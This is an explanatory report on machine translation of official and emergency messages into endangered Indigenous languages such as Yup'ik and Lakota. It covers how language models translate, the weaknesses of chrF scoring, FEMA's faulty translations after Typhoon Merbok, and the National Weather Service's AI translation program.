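# Machine Translation of Official Messages into Endangered Indigenous Languages

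## Official messages, endangered languages and how machine translation works

An official message is a text that a public body uses to inform people of a right, duty, service or danger, such as a voting notice, aid form or evacuation order. Some of the people who need these texts speak an Indigenous language such as Lakota, Yup'ik or Inuktitut. Until recently, a public body had to find a human translator, often at short notice, or send the message in English only. With machine translation, which uses a computer to convert text from one language into another, an official can now paste in an English notice and within seconds get back text that looks like a translation.

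When a program translates an official message, nobody involved reads both versions. The official who orders the translation cannot read it, and the recipients usually first see it when it arrives in the mail or on a phone, perhaps without the English original. A human translator knows both languages and takes responsibility for the wording, which a program does not do.

Researchers who test these systems face a similar problem. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial services from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on pandemic messages in 36 languages. More than half of these languages had no commercial translation system in 2020, and now nearly all have at least one. But the team had people judge translations from only a few languages into English. Human judges cost money and would have been hard to find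 for some of the languages.

### What makes a language endangered or low-resource

An endangered language is one that children are ceasing to learn, so it may lose its last speakers. The age of the speakers matters more than their number, so a language with many thousands of speakers can still be endangered if its children are growing up speaking another one. UNESCO's *Language Vitality and Endangerment* (2003) grades languages largely by the youngest generation that still speaks them. The youngest speakers are of the parents' generation in a "definitively endangered" language, grandparents in a "severely endangered" one, and great-grandparents, who often remember only part of the language, in a "critically endangered" one. According to *Endangered Languages*, a page of the widely used language catalogue Ethnologue, parents usually start using only the dominant language with their children,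 and transmission then shrinks and may stop. *Translation and data ethics* (Moorkens and Jannet, 2026) cites an estimate that 44% of the world's languages were endangered as of 2025.

A low-resource language has little digital text from which a translation system can learn. The most useful text is parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their human translations. *Omnilingual MT*, a report from Meta by Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), classes a language as low-resource if it has fewer than a million parallel documents and as extremely low-resource if it has fewer than 40,000. Most of these documents are single sentences. The report uses these thresholds because translation quality shifts at about those points. A language with a Bible translation and one other source has roughly 40,000 parallel documents. A system trained mostly on such text is poorly prepared to translate an aid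 form, because Bible translations cover few subjects and often use old and formal language.

The two conditions often coincide because parallel text has to be written by people who know both languages well. Alastruey and colleagues observe that, for most underserved languages, the older generation speaks the language natively along with the country's official language. Younger people have often moved to the cities and may know English, but they are less proficient in their grandparents' language. Someone who wants to commission ten thousand good sentence pairs may find few people able to write them.

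The overlap is not complete, though, because languages with many speakers can also have little training data. Aymara and Guarani, two South American languages, have sizable communities of speakers, but Dhawan, Grant and colleagues (2026) started with 6,531 Aymara–Spanish and 26,032 Guarani–Spanish training pairs in *Improving Indigenous Language Machine Translation with Synthetic Data and Language-Specific Preprocessing*.

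### How a language model translates

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast text to predict the next piece of text. The pieces, or tokens, are words and fragments of words from a fixed list, the model's vocabulary. To translate, the model takes in the English sentence together with a request to translate it. It then gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks a likely one, appends it, and repeats the calculation with the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole translation is the product of these steps:

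P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Here x is the source sentence and y₁, y₂, y₃ are the pieces of the translation in order. Each factor depends on the source sentence, which keeps the translation faithful, and on the pieces already produced, which keep it fluent because some pieces tend to follow others in the target language.

Suppose a system is translating a notice about when the polls close and has produced "the polls close at". Seven, eight or nine o'clock would all read fluently, so the system has to rely on the source text to choose the right hour. If the link to the source is weak, the system can produce a well-formed sentence with the wrong hour. *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes a related failure, in which too much weight on fluency causes parts of the source to be left out of the translation.

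*Context Gates for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers cut the influence of the source sentence inside a neural translator to 80% and then to 50% of its normal strength. The translations became more fluent and less accurate. The system was of an older kind than an LLM, and the researchers weakened the source's influence deliberately, but a scarcity of parallel sentences plausibly has a similar effect. A model that has seen few parallel sentences in a language has had little chance to learn which English words go with which words of that language, even if it has seen enough of the language to string plausible words together.

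Moorkens and Jannet point out that LLMs' ability to translate seems to arise less from parallel text than from patterns across all their training data. The total amount of text in a language therefore matters as well. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) estimates this amount without access to the training data. Qian and Scherrer split 3,000 sentences of a language into a model's tokens and calculated what share of the model's vocabulary appeared. Arabic used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens of one Chinese model, or 1.63%. Across nearly all of the 15 models they tested, languages with a lower share got worse translations. Models that write out intermediate reasoning wrote more of it when the target language had a low share, but this improved translations for only some of the models. The 13 languages tested included Khmer and Tamil but no endangered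 language, so applying the finding to Lakota or Yup'ik is an extrapolation, but it suggests that translations into them would be worse.

A model's training text may also distort its translations. Moorkens and Jannet cite research showing that the grammar of large languages "bleeds" into output in small ones, so a sentence can have the right words in English order.

The program still produces a sentence, because the probabilities at each step add up to one and some token can always be chosen, however little evidence supports it. An LLM can write that it is unable to translate, but only if training has made that reply more likely than an attempt. The program can therefore invent a translation that looks like the target language but does not have the same meaning as the source, or that is not in that language at all.

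### Translating into a language and out of it

When a model translates from an endangered language into English, it interprets a language for which it has little data and writes in the language it has seen most. When it translates into the endangered language, it has to produce all of its output from that scarce data.

Official messages are translated out of English, and Bansal and colleagues found that nearly all systems did markedly worse in that direction than into English, especially for low-resource languages. On a 100-point scale, Google's translations scored 61 from Amharic into English and 36 from English into Amharic. GPT-5.4 scored 61 and 31. About half of the languages that the aid group Translators without Borders had marked as priorities had at least one system with usable output into English, but only Lingala and Khmer had one with usable output from English.

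Some of the gap may come from how translations are scored. As Alastruey and colleagues note, automatic scores are generally not meant for comparing output in different target languages, and a language with long words that take many forms tends to score lower for the same quality.

*The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) tested two multilingual models on word translation and examined the intermediate stages of the calculation as well as the final answer. With a low-resource target language, the models had often already found the right concept, as a word from a major language, but failed in the last stages to turn it into the target language. This failure accounted for more than half of the errors in 65% of language pairs for one model and 78% for the other. With a low-resource source language, the models mostly failed earlier, at finding the concept. The task covered only single words,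 so it leaves out grammar, which makes writing in the language harder still. Meta's researchers call the same weakness a "generation bottleneck".

A practical consequence is that a model's good English rendering of, say, a Yup'ik text is no evidence that it can write Yup'ik.

### Long words, dialects and rival spellings

English builds some words out of parts, such as *unhelpfulness* (un + help + ful + ness). Polysynthetic languages such as Yup'ik and Inuktitut do this far more, and a single word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. That word may contain the verb, who acts, on whom, and whether the statement is negative. Many such words will occur once or never in the training text, so a translation system has to assemble them from parts, and one wrong part can change who must do what.

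Tokens are poorly suited to this job because their boundaries follow letter patterns that are frequent in the training data, most of which is in other languages. Dhawan and colleagues suspect that this held back their Aymara system, whose score rose only from 27 to 31 out of 100 when they added about 29,000 machine-made sentence pairs to the training data. Aymara is not usually classed as polysynthetic, but it also builds words from long chains of suffixes.

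Their data also contain words that were already split into pieces. In the Quechua training text, *sinchi* appears as *sin ch i*, with spacing errors unrelated to the word's structure. In Aymara, the apostrophe is part of certain consonants, but the files had split *jach'a* into *jach 'a*. The team wrote rules to rejoin such words. In a training set of a few thousand sentences, the correct form may not outnumber the damaged one.

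Spelling is a further problem because one language may have several competing orthographies, or spelling systems, each supported by different schools, churches or regions. A program treats the same word in two orthographies as two different words, which splits a small body of text into even smaller ones. Its output may then combine spellings in ways that no reader would.

Dialects raise a similar problem, and the system may pick the wrong one. When Bansal and colleagues asked for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini gave them Sorani, another variety of Kurdish, in every sentence. For Tigrinya, neither Google nor Microsoft indicated whether its service produced the Eritrean or the Ethiopian variety.

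### Scoring a translation with chrF

Most accuracy figures in this field are automatic scores. For languages with long words, the usual choice is chrF, which Maja Popović proposed in 2015. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short letter sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. A word with the right stem and a wrong ending therefore gets partial credit, while it gets none under scores that compare whole words, such as the older BLEU.

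In the standard version, which *Out of the BLEU* (2022) sets out, the calculation ignores spaces and lists every sequence of one letter, two letters and so on up to six. For each length, precision is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's sequences that also occur in the translation. If a sequence repeats, *StatLLM* (2025) gives the rule: the smaller of the two counts applies. Averaging over the six lengths gives one precision P and one recall R, and these combine as

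chrF = 100 × (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

with β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and word pairs. The scores for Amharic and Aymara above are chrF++ scores.

*ACES* (2022), a collection of sentences for testing such measures, pairs the reference "I hated every bit of school!" with the wrong translation "I loved every bit of school!" Each has 23 characters, counting the exclamation mark but not the spaces, so precision and recall are equal and chrF is the average of the last column.

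| Sequence length | Sequences in each sentence | Shared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 20 | 0.870 |
| 2 | 22 | 18 | 0.818 |
| 3 | 21 | 17 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 20 | 16 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 19 | 15 | 0.789 |
| 6 | 18 | 14 | 0.778 |

The average is 0.811, so the translation with the opposite meaning scores 81.1. The correct alternative in *ACES*, "I loathed every bit of school!", has a precision of 0.765 and a recall of 0.840, so it scores 82.4, only 1.3 points more.

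A missing "not" does similar damage in an official message. If the reference is "Do not drink the water" and the translation is "Do drink the water", the translation scores 73 on chrF and 72 on chrF++. Bansal and colleagues treat a chrF++ average of 45 as one of two thresholds for usable output, though they say the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) compared automatic scores with human judgments of competing translation systems and found that the two agreed less when the sentences contained a negation. Agreement fell most for BLEU, but it also fell for chrF++.

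A low chrF is therefore more informative than a high one. Output that shares few letter sequences with the reference is probably bad, unless it uses another dialect or orthography, but output that shares many may still give people the wrong instructions. Computing the score also requires a human translation of the same message. A public body issuing a new evacuation order does not have one, and if it did, it could send that translation instead of the machine's.

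## Emergency messages: aid forms in Alaska and weather warnings

In September 2022, the remnants of Typhoon Merbok moved about 1,000 miles north through the Bering Strait, damaging homes, boats and hunting camps along Alaska's western coast. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to tell people how to apply for disaster aid. Many of them speak Yup'ik or Iñupiaq, so the agency hired Accent on Languages, a translation company in Berkeley, California, to translate its news releases and brochures. Speakers of the two languages could not understand the translations.

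According to Thiessen's (2023) Associated Press article, *'Your husband is a polar bear, skinny'*, Central Yup'ik has about 10,000 speakers in 68 villages, and children learn it as their first language in 17 of them. Iñupiaq, spoken farther north, has about 3,000 speakers.

### How speakers found the errors

Julia Jimmie, who grew up speaking Yup'ik, translates for KYUK, the public radio station in Bethel. She could not make sense of the FEMA documents when they reached the station. The reporter Emily Schwing asked speakers elsewhere about the text for KYUK's *Lost in translation*, the first report on the case. Two on Nelson Island said it was not Central Yup'ik, a speaker from Chevak said it was not the related Cup'ik, and speakers of Siberian Yupik could not understand it either.

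Gary Holton, a linguist who spent 20 years documenting Alaska's Native languages, recognized the source. In the 1940s Ekaterina Rubtsova had interviewed people on Russia's Chukotka Peninsula, across the Bering Strait, about their daily life and stories. A translated edition of her interview notes is on the website of the Alaska Native Language Center in Fairbanks. Holton told Thiessen that searching it for words from the FEMA documents produced "hit after hit". Where the English release had the heading "State News Desk", the supposed Yup'ik version had a sentence meaning "when she said so, the dog ran farther off from the curtain". A passage about the Small Business Administration had become a remark about drawing a line on the ice. Another sentence, about a man going hunting and bringing nothing back, had "Alaska" inserted in the middle.

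The Iñupiaq documents had different errors. At least one, a brochure, was written in the syllabic characters of Inuktitut, a language of northeastern Canada, although Iñupiaq uses a version of the Latin alphabet. Two Inuktitut speakers in Canada told KYUK that they could not understand it either. Tara Sweeney, a former Assistant Secretary of Indian Affairs whose great-grandfather devised the Iñupiaq alphabet, pointed out that the translations contained the letter "e", which Iñupiaq does not use.

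Some FEMA staff had doubts about the translations before the problems became public. Tom Kempton, a spokesperson, said the Iñupiaq text had looked "hieroglyphic" when it first arrived. But Kempton does not read either language, and the translations were already up to two weeks late. The agency sent them to at least two radio stations and two newspapers. In October, congressional staff came across the Iñupiaq text at the Alaska Federation of Natives, the state's largest annual Native gathering, and told FEMA that the translations had many problems. FEMA removed the documents from its website and hired an Alaska-based company instead.

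Kempton became suspicious because the script was visibly not the Latin alphabet. The Yup'ik documents used Latin letters and real words from a related language, so an English-speaking official had much less reason to suspect a problem.

The way the agency bought translations made an error like this hard to catch. In slides for a talk that listed Merbok as a case study, FEMA staff wrote that the agency's language vendors came through a bulk agreement held by its parent department, Homeland Security. They also warned that Central and Siberian Yupik differ, as do the Iñupiaq dialects, and listed "issues of timeliness and quality control". Kristi Cruz, an attorney in Seattle, told the magazine High Country News that the case showed the failure of using a "one-stop shop" for every language. Cruz and Holton also said that translators of these languages have no formal certification and that agency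 staff rarely check the finished text.

Even a competent translation can be in the wrong language. High Country News found that the federal Election Assistance Commission had published a mail-in voter registration form labeled Yup'ik that was in Siberian Yupik, which has about a tenth as many speakers. The commission would not explain how that happened or say what it had paid for the translation.

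### What FEMA paid, and what people lost

Reports of the case give three different sums, and they do not all describe the same thing.

| Sum | What it was |
|---|---|
| $27,800 | The amount FEMA agreed to spend, as a federal database lists it |
| $5,116.41 | What the company says FEMA paid it, for work in several languages |
| $3,385.13 | The part billed for Yup'ik and Iñupiaq, which the company says it refunded |

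KYUK first reported the $27,800 as money paid. Caroline Lee, the company's chief executive, later said that the order had expired before FEMA used the full amount. Thiessen wrote in January 2023 that the company would refund the $5,116 it had received. High Country News gives more detailed figures, including a refund of $3,385.13, and KYUK's *Company to refund FEMA for botched Yup'ik and Iñupiaq translations* gives the same account in round numbers. The common summary, that FEMA paid $27,800 and got $5,116 back, is therefore probably wrong about both amounts. The lower figures come from Lee, though FEMA agrees that the company reimbursed it for the faulty work.

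It is less clear whether the documents cost anyone money. A FEMA spokesperson told Thiessen that no one had been denied aid because of the errors. A state official said that the documents were a small part of an effort that also took registrations in person, online and by phone. About 1,300 people had been approved for aid by then. Holton said that many residents are bilingual and can struggle through an English form. Sweeney disagreed, telling KYUK that the government was denying services to people in a time of need.

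FEMA's assurance covers only people who applied. Someone who opened the brochure, understood nothing and gave up would not be recorded as a denial, so the figures cannot rule out that some people missed out on aid this way.

The translations also caused harm unrelated to money. Sweeney's mother had been beaten at school for speaking her language, and now the federal government was handing out nonsense presented as that language. Holton called the copying offensive because the sentences were the words of people's grandparents and great-grandparents, recorded so that others could learn from them.

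### The investigation and FEMA's new rules

In September 2023 the civil rights office of the Department of Homeland Security, citing KYUK's reporting, told FEMA's leaders that it had opened an investigation. According to KYUK's *FEMA under civil rights investigation*, the office wanted to know whether there were "systemic problems" in how FEMA works with Alaska's Indigenous communities, and whether the agency had broken any laws, regulations or policies of its own. FEMA's tribal affairs advocate, Kelbie Kennedy, had already said that the failure was the first of its kind and not systemic. No findings from the investigation are publicly known.

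FEMA said in January 2023 that it no longer worked with Accent on Languages. But federal spending records showed nearly $480,000 in contracts between the two opened since September 2022, not counting the one FEMA ended. KYUK could not establish how much of that money FEMA had paid. Lee said the company had overhauled how it vets translators and now required them to sign a code of ethics.

By autumn 2025 FEMA had changed its rules. A spokesperson told High Country News that the agency now uses only "Alaska-based vendors" for Alaska Native languages, gives priority to vendors in disaster-hit areas, and requires a second quality-control review of every translation. The vendor rule makes translators more likely to know the right dialect. The value of the second review depends on who does it, which the spokesperson's account does not specify. A reviewer who cannot read Yup'ik could check little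 beyond dates, names and web addresses.

### Why the Merbok case is not known to involve AI

The evidence suggests that the Merbok documents, often cited as an early case of bad AI translation, were copied from existing text. Holton told High Country News that it took less than 30 seconds to see that someone had copied whole forms verbatim, and a search of an online text confirmed where the sentences came from. The timing also counts against an AI chatbot, since FEMA was distributing the documents in October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. Google Translate did not offer Yup'ik or Iñupiaq.

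The origin of the Inuktitut brochure is less clear. Microsoft had offered machine translation into Inuktitut since 2021, so a program could have produced the text, but nobody has shown that one did. Neither the translation company nor FEMA has publicly explained how the errors happened.

The case is still relevant to AI because the agency was in the same position as an official who uses a chatbot to translate a notice. It needed to publish quickly, could not read what it was sending, and speakers saw the text only after its release.

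A language model would make some of these problems worse. The Rubtsova collection is probably in a model's training data, because so little else in these languages is online, and the model could well mix Siberian words into a Central Yup'ik notice. Holton was able to prove what had happened by searching for the phrases, but a model's sentences would seldom match a page word for word, so an invented translation may have no original to find. It would also arrive in seconds instead of up to two weeks late, so there would be no delay to prompt questions.

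### Typhoon Halong and Prisma International

In October 2025 the remnants of another storm, Typhoon Halong, struck the same region. They displaced more than 1,500 people and killed at least one, in the village of Kwigillingok. On October 21, the day before the federal government approved a disaster declaration, the Minneapolis company Prisma International advertised for translators and interpreters of Yup'ik, Iñupiaq and other Alaska Native languages.

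Prisma's website describes tools that "combine AI and human expertise", and in its advertisement the company asked translators to work in a computer-assisted translation tool. Such a tool shows a document sentence by sentence, usually with a suggested translation to accept or correct. The suggestion may come from earlier human translations or from machine translation. Prisma also says that clients can choose to use only human translators.

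High Country News found that Prisma had contracted with FEMA more than 30 times in recent years, in more than a dozen states, though apparently never with the federal government in Alaska. Several Yup'ik speakers said a company representative had contacted them and described Prisma as a FEMA contractor. FEMA would not say whether it planned to use the company in Alaska. It also did not directly say whether it has a policy on AI in translation or on data sovereignty, a people's right to decide how data about them is used. Prisma did not respond to questions.

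There is no evidence that Prisma translated anything for Halong, or that any machine-generated Yup'ik text reached the public. Hiring a Minneapolis company would seem to conflict with FEMA's own rule on Alaska-based vendors, unless the rule allows local subcontractors. In an interview for KYUK's *Halong highlights questions around use of AI for translating Indigenous languages*, the magazine's reporter, Annie Rosenthal, said that Prisma always seems to use AI alongside human translators.

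Jimmie, whom Prisma had contacted, told High Country News that she would have been happy to translate for FEMA. But she thought AI would struggle with Yup'ik, because a speaker has to understand the subject before building the word for it. This is largely why polysynthetic languages are hard for these systems. Crystal Hill-Pennington, who teaches Native law at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, was concerned that a company could train its system on Indigenous translators' work and keep selling the result without them.

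Human interpreters provided some of the language help after Halong. The State of Alaska's *2025 West Coast Storm Newsletter* (2026) describes how Moses Marr'aq Wiseman, a Yup'ik speaker from Chefornak, interpreted for evacuees in Anchorage shelters, using a new online glossary of behavioral health terms. Yup'ik speakers, interpreters and medical professionals had spent several years making the glossary with a state grant, but it went online only in December 2025, about two months after the storm.

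### How the National Weather Service translates with AI

The US National Weather Service began an AI translation project in 2021. It now publishes AI translations of its forecasts, watches and warnings in Spanish, Simplified Chinese, Vietnamese, French and Samoan, none of which is native to North America.

Before that, the agency depended on bilingual forecasters. Translation was slow and often fell to people who were also running the forecast (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, 2026). According to the project's own account, *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025), the agency first tried a Google system, then hired Lilt, a company whose software learns from a translator's corrections. In a nine-month pilot, forecasters in San Juan, Puerto Rico, worked on three kinds of hurricane bulletin. The software drafted each sentence, a forecaster corrected it,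 and the system reused the corrected version whenever the same English sentence appeared again.

Hurricane bulletins repeat much of their wording, so this saved much of the work. A public advisory on a tropical cyclone had taken 45 minutes to an hour to translate by hand, and by 2023 it took five to seven minutes. The share of words that the software predicted as the forecaster wanted them rose from an estimated 65% before training to 99%. The 99% figure is for familiar text with an expert at the keyboard, so it is weak evidence of how the system performs alone.

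The training needed far more text than an endangered language usually has. Lilt's linguists went through about 44,000 sentences of past San Juan translations and removed over 9,000 inconsistencies, such as outdated terms. For each new language, the team now starts with roughly 60,000 to 80,000 words of translated weather text, in addition to a general model already trained on the language. The training also needed people who knew how different communities speak. San Juan's forecasters had always used *tronada* for "thunderstorm", but Cuban and Mexican staff did not recognize the word, so the team changed it to *tormenta eléctrica*.

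General translation tools do worse on warnings, even in Spanish. Grist, an environmental news site, reports that Google Translate has translated the "watch" in "tornado watch" as the word for a clock and the "brush" in "brush fires" as the word for a hairbrush. During Hurricane Beryl in 2024, Facebook's automatic translator translated a correct Spanish phrase for "storm surge" into English as "cyclonic dizziness".

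### Checking warnings that no forecaster has read

Tornado warnings are too urgent for human review, so the software can also translate without it. Lilt's accuracy score does not cover text produced this way, so the agency built its own check using round-trip translation. A separate model without the weather training translates each message back into English, and a program scores the result against the original to check whether the meaning was preserved. According to the poster *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026), this check runs automatically on every translation, and a dashboard shows staff which languages and message types need more training.

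This check can help staff who read only English. If FEMA had been able to translate its Yup'ik documents reliably back into English, staff would have seen sentences about dogs and ice in place of the aid instructions. But if the model handles a language poorly, its English translation may itself be made up.

The scores can be misleading even for widely spoken languages. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues tested the title "Tropical Weather Outlook". The machine's Spanish was identical to the preferred human translation, but when translated back into English it became "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics" and scored 29.6 on chrF++, just under the 30 that the project's benchmarks treat as bad. The machine's French differed from the human version, but it became "Tropical weather forecast" and scored 38.7. They chose a very short phrase to show how the measures behave, and they warn that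 word-matching scores run low on short texts. The agency relies mainly on BLEU and on COMET, a neural score meant to compare meaning. It found that chrF++ and two similar scores were often too low on text with proper names and numbers, and that how well a measure worked depended on the language pair.

The round trip would probably also have missed the problem with *tronada*. A model would correctly translate the word back as "thunderstorm", and the English would not show that many readers in the United States do not know the Spanish word. The team learned this by asking Spanish speakers from different countries.

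Readers can rate each translation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a low rating sends the text to a human reviewer. Every page has a notice in the reader's language saying that the translation may contain errors and omissions, and that "if there is any doubt, the English text is always the authorized version". The notice is honest about the risk of errors, but readers who need the translation because they cannot read English cannot follow this advice.

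### Which languages the project leaves out

The agency gives priority to a language if more than 35% of its US speakers, and at least 200,000 people, have limited English. The 2026 list has ten languages, including Arabic, Korean and Somali. Yup'ik cannot qualify because it has only about 10,000 speakers. Samoan is not on the list either, but the agency translates into it because its office in Pago Pago, American Samoa, serves people who need it. The agency could in principle make a similar local exception for western Alaska.

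Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues acknowledge the gap. They attribute it to the "primarily oral nature" of Indigenous and Alaska Native languages and to the lack of large bodies of digital text, and they call for investment and partnership with cultural groups. They are right about the lack of data, but their description of the languages as oral needs qualifying. Jimmie told KYUK that she texts her children in Yup'ik and that people post in it on Facebook.

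A smaller obstacle is that the agency's systems transmit only a basic set of Latin characters, so they cannot send the *ñ* in "Iñupiaq".

### The 2025 pause and the order on English

On April 1, 2025, the Weather Service announced that it had suspended all automated translation because its contract with Lilt had lapsed. Its southern region also stopped radio translations and, according to an internal memo that Grist reviewed, did not plan to return to the earlier method. Eos' *Weather alert translations on hold until further notice* (2025) reports that the agency reinstated the contract on April 24 and expected service back by April 28. The gap lasted about three weeks, during the spring tornado season.

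The new contract was worth $600,000 a year, down from about $1 million, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service’s AI translation project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). The agency could not start on any more languages before April 2026, and it now has limited ability to improve the existing models.

A month before the lapse, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States and withdrew a Clinton-era order on serving people with limited English. The Weather Service asked for no money for the translation project in the 2026 budget because it was waiting for guidance on the order. In July 2025 the Justice Department told agencies to cut "non-essential" multilingual services and to use technology, including AI, to bridge language barriers more cheaply. These instructions could lead an agency to replace paid human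 translators with unreviewed machine output, but they did not change the statutes. FEMA's slides on language access cite the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and a section of the Stafford Act, the main US disaster relief law, that forbids discrimination in disaster aid on grounds including English proficiency.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the project in *Weather Safety* (January 2026). It found that the National Hurricane Center and about a quarter of forecast offices were using the AI translations. It also found that the Weather Service had not set measurable goals, documented what resources the project needed, or updated its plan. GAO recommended a new plan covering all of this, and the Weather Service's parent body agreed. GAO's page still lists the recommendation as open.

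The project's reach in 2026 is a little uncertain. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported 36 local offices and five languages, based on the GAO report. The 2026 poster by Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues lists 31 offices delivering warnings in up to 12 languages, without naming them. The poster's language count may include human translations or planned ones.

### Templates translated in advance

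The AI translations appear on websites and in forecasts, but not in the alerts sent to phones. The Weather Service writes those alerts in English and Spanish. Its Spanish alerts use templates it developed with FEMA and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks. It adopted the templates because phone carriers do not support all the characters that Spanish needs, but using templates also avoids any risk of a new mistranslation during a storm.

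The FCC is extending the method. The FCC's *Emergency Alert System; Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2023) required participating phone companies to support templates stored on the phone in English, American Sign Language and the country's 13 other most widely spoken languages. The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2025) adopted the details, and the version in the Federal Register (2026) covers 18 kinds of emergency and takes effect on June 12, 2028.

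When officials send an alert, they choose the template for the emergency and fill in up to four items: the sending agency, the place, the time the danger is expected to end, and an optional web address. The phone then displays the stored wording in the chosen language, followed by the English. Because translators prepare the wording in advance, they can debate it, test it on readers and correct it before an emergency.

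A template cannot include details such as which road is open or where the shelter is, and it does not help in an emergency outside the 18. GAO notes that alerts from state and local authorities may carry essential information, such as evacuation orders, that Weather Service alerts do not. From the end of 2019 to the end of 2024, those authorities sent most of their phone alerts in English only.

Languages are again chosen by number of speakers, which unfortunately leaves out every Indigenous language, even though the method suits them better than AI does. Good translators could translate eighteen short messages in a few days, while the Weather Service wants at least 60,000 words to start training a model. Yup'ik adds an ending to a noun where English puts "in" or "to" before it, so a place name inserted into a blank in the template might be ungrammatical. A translator could avoid this by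 putting the place name on its own line.

### When nobody translates

In December 2021, a family of Guatemalan immigrants in Mayfield, Kentucky, received a tornado alert in English on their phones and did not understand it. When another alert came in Spanish, they ran downstairs. Ten minutes later, the tornado destroyed the floor they had been on. This is a rare case in which the same people received both an untranslated and a translated alert. Grist took the story from a study of how immigrant communities responded to the warnings.

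In August 2023 a wildfire approached Yellowknife, the capital of Canada's Northwest Territories, and the government ordered the city's roughly 20,000 residents to leave. The emergency alerts went out in English and French. Nine of the territory's eleven official languages are Indigenous, including Tłı̨chǫ, Gwich'in and Inuktitut.

The harm from this is difficult to measure. Many speakers of the nine languages also know English, and the city emptied and the fire did not reach it. But an elder with little English had to rely on a relative or neighbor to explain an order to leave home, and a person living alone might have had neither. Officials avoided the FEMA contractor's mistake by not translating the alerts at all. They could have avoided both mistranslated and untranslated alerts by asking speakers to translate an evacuation order before the fire season began.

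## Lakota: what tests of current models show

Researchers have tested the strongest general-purpose models on Lakota, a Siouan language of North and South Dakota, and found them unreliable. The language has few speakers, many spellings, and very little clean digital text.

### Speakers and spellings

Estimates of the number of speakers vary widely. Wright, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR*, put it at about 2,000, most of them elders. Parankusham, Rizk and Santosh (2025), in *LakotaBERT*, also give 2,000, out of a Lakota population of 170,000, or about one person in 85. Ethnologue's 2010 figure was about 6,300, according to the Rosetta Project's *Rosetta Spotlight*. A nonprofit's project application, MIT Solve's *AI Lakota Language Learning Model*, gives about 1,000 fluent speakers. Some of the difference is in what is counted, since "fluent"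 is a stricter test than "speaker", and Wright and colleagues use "Lakota" for both Lakota and the closely related Dakota.

The two research teams disagree on whether Lakota and Dakota are one language. Wright and colleagues treat them as varieties whose speakers understand each other, while Parankusham and colleagues count them as separate languages that share about 70% of their vocabulary. A model trained on both could mix them in one notice, much as GPT-5.4 produced the wrong variety of Kurdish.

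Linguists and community members have devised more than ten orthographies for Lakota in over a century. In the 1930s the linguist Ella Deloria typed her manuscripts and added the accents by hand. Lakota words in her spelling have about three times as many accents and similar marks as words in the system that the University of Colorado's Lakota project used in the 1970s. The Lakota Language Consortium, a nonprofit, later developed the Standard Lakota Orthography, which is closely related to the Colorado system. Many community members object to a single standard, and people at Standing Rock, who teach with this one, call it the "suggested" orthography.

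A Lakota speaker on Wright's team rewrote one of Deloria's sentences in the suggested orthography, and nearly every word changed. Deloria's *ak'é* became *akhé*, for example, and *p'á* became *phá*. If a translation system produces *ak'é*, which is correct in Deloria's spelling, and the human reference has *akhé*, three of the four single characters match, as does one of the three pairs, but none of the longer sequences do. The chrF score is the average of 75, 33, 0 and 0, which is 27 out of 100.

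### How a lost marker changes who must act

In Wright and colleagues' short account of the grammar, a Lakota verb with no markers means that he, she or it does something now. Speakers add markers for other persons and for the plural. Parankusham and colleagues give *Kichicagipi* (which they print without accents), meaning "they avoid each other out of respect", as an example of how much one word can express.

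If a notice says "You vote at the school", the Lakota verb needs a marker for "you". If the system leaves it out, the sentence means "He or she votes at the school". The sentence still looks correct because the bare verb is an ordinary word, so a reader could reasonably conclude that it is about somebody else.

To translate "We will call you" in an aid letter, the system needs a verb that identifies both who calls and whom they call. If it swaps them, applicants will read that they have to call the agency. Turning "You must call us" into "We will call you" is probably more harmful, since applicants may wait for a call that never comes and miss the deadline.

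Person markers in Lakota are often a single syllable, so a mistake in one hardly changes a score that counts shared letters. Checking the translation word by word in a dictionary could even mislead an official. Without a tool for looking up inflected verbs, the official would find a bare verb used by mistake but not the correct inflected form. The Minnesota Legislature's *Dakota Lemmatizer and Dictionary Expansion Project* describes a plan to make inflected verbs searchable in an online Dakota dictionary, using a program that matches each form to its entry.

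### Robertson's test of frontier models

The most direct evidence on translation is Lance Robertson's *Evaluating Frontier LLM Translation Capability for Lakota* (2026), a test of the most capable models of the time. Wright and colleagues summarize its finding in one sentence, saying that "even frontier models cannot translate reliably in Lakota". They do not name the models or give scores, nor do they say how many sentences Robertson used, whether the models translated into or out of Lakota, or whether Lakota speakers judged the results.

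For official messages, the most important of these gaps is the direction of translation. If the models failed at translating Lakota into English, they would probably do worse at translating into Lakota, which is usually harder. If they failed only at translating into Lakota, agency staff might still use them to get the gist of a letter from a Lakota speaker. Models that "cannot translate reliably" may still get some translations right, but even a model that gets most notices right would be unsafe for an agency whose staff cannot tell which ones are wrong. Whichever direction was tested, the finding is a strong reason not to send the public machine-written Lakota that no speaker has read.

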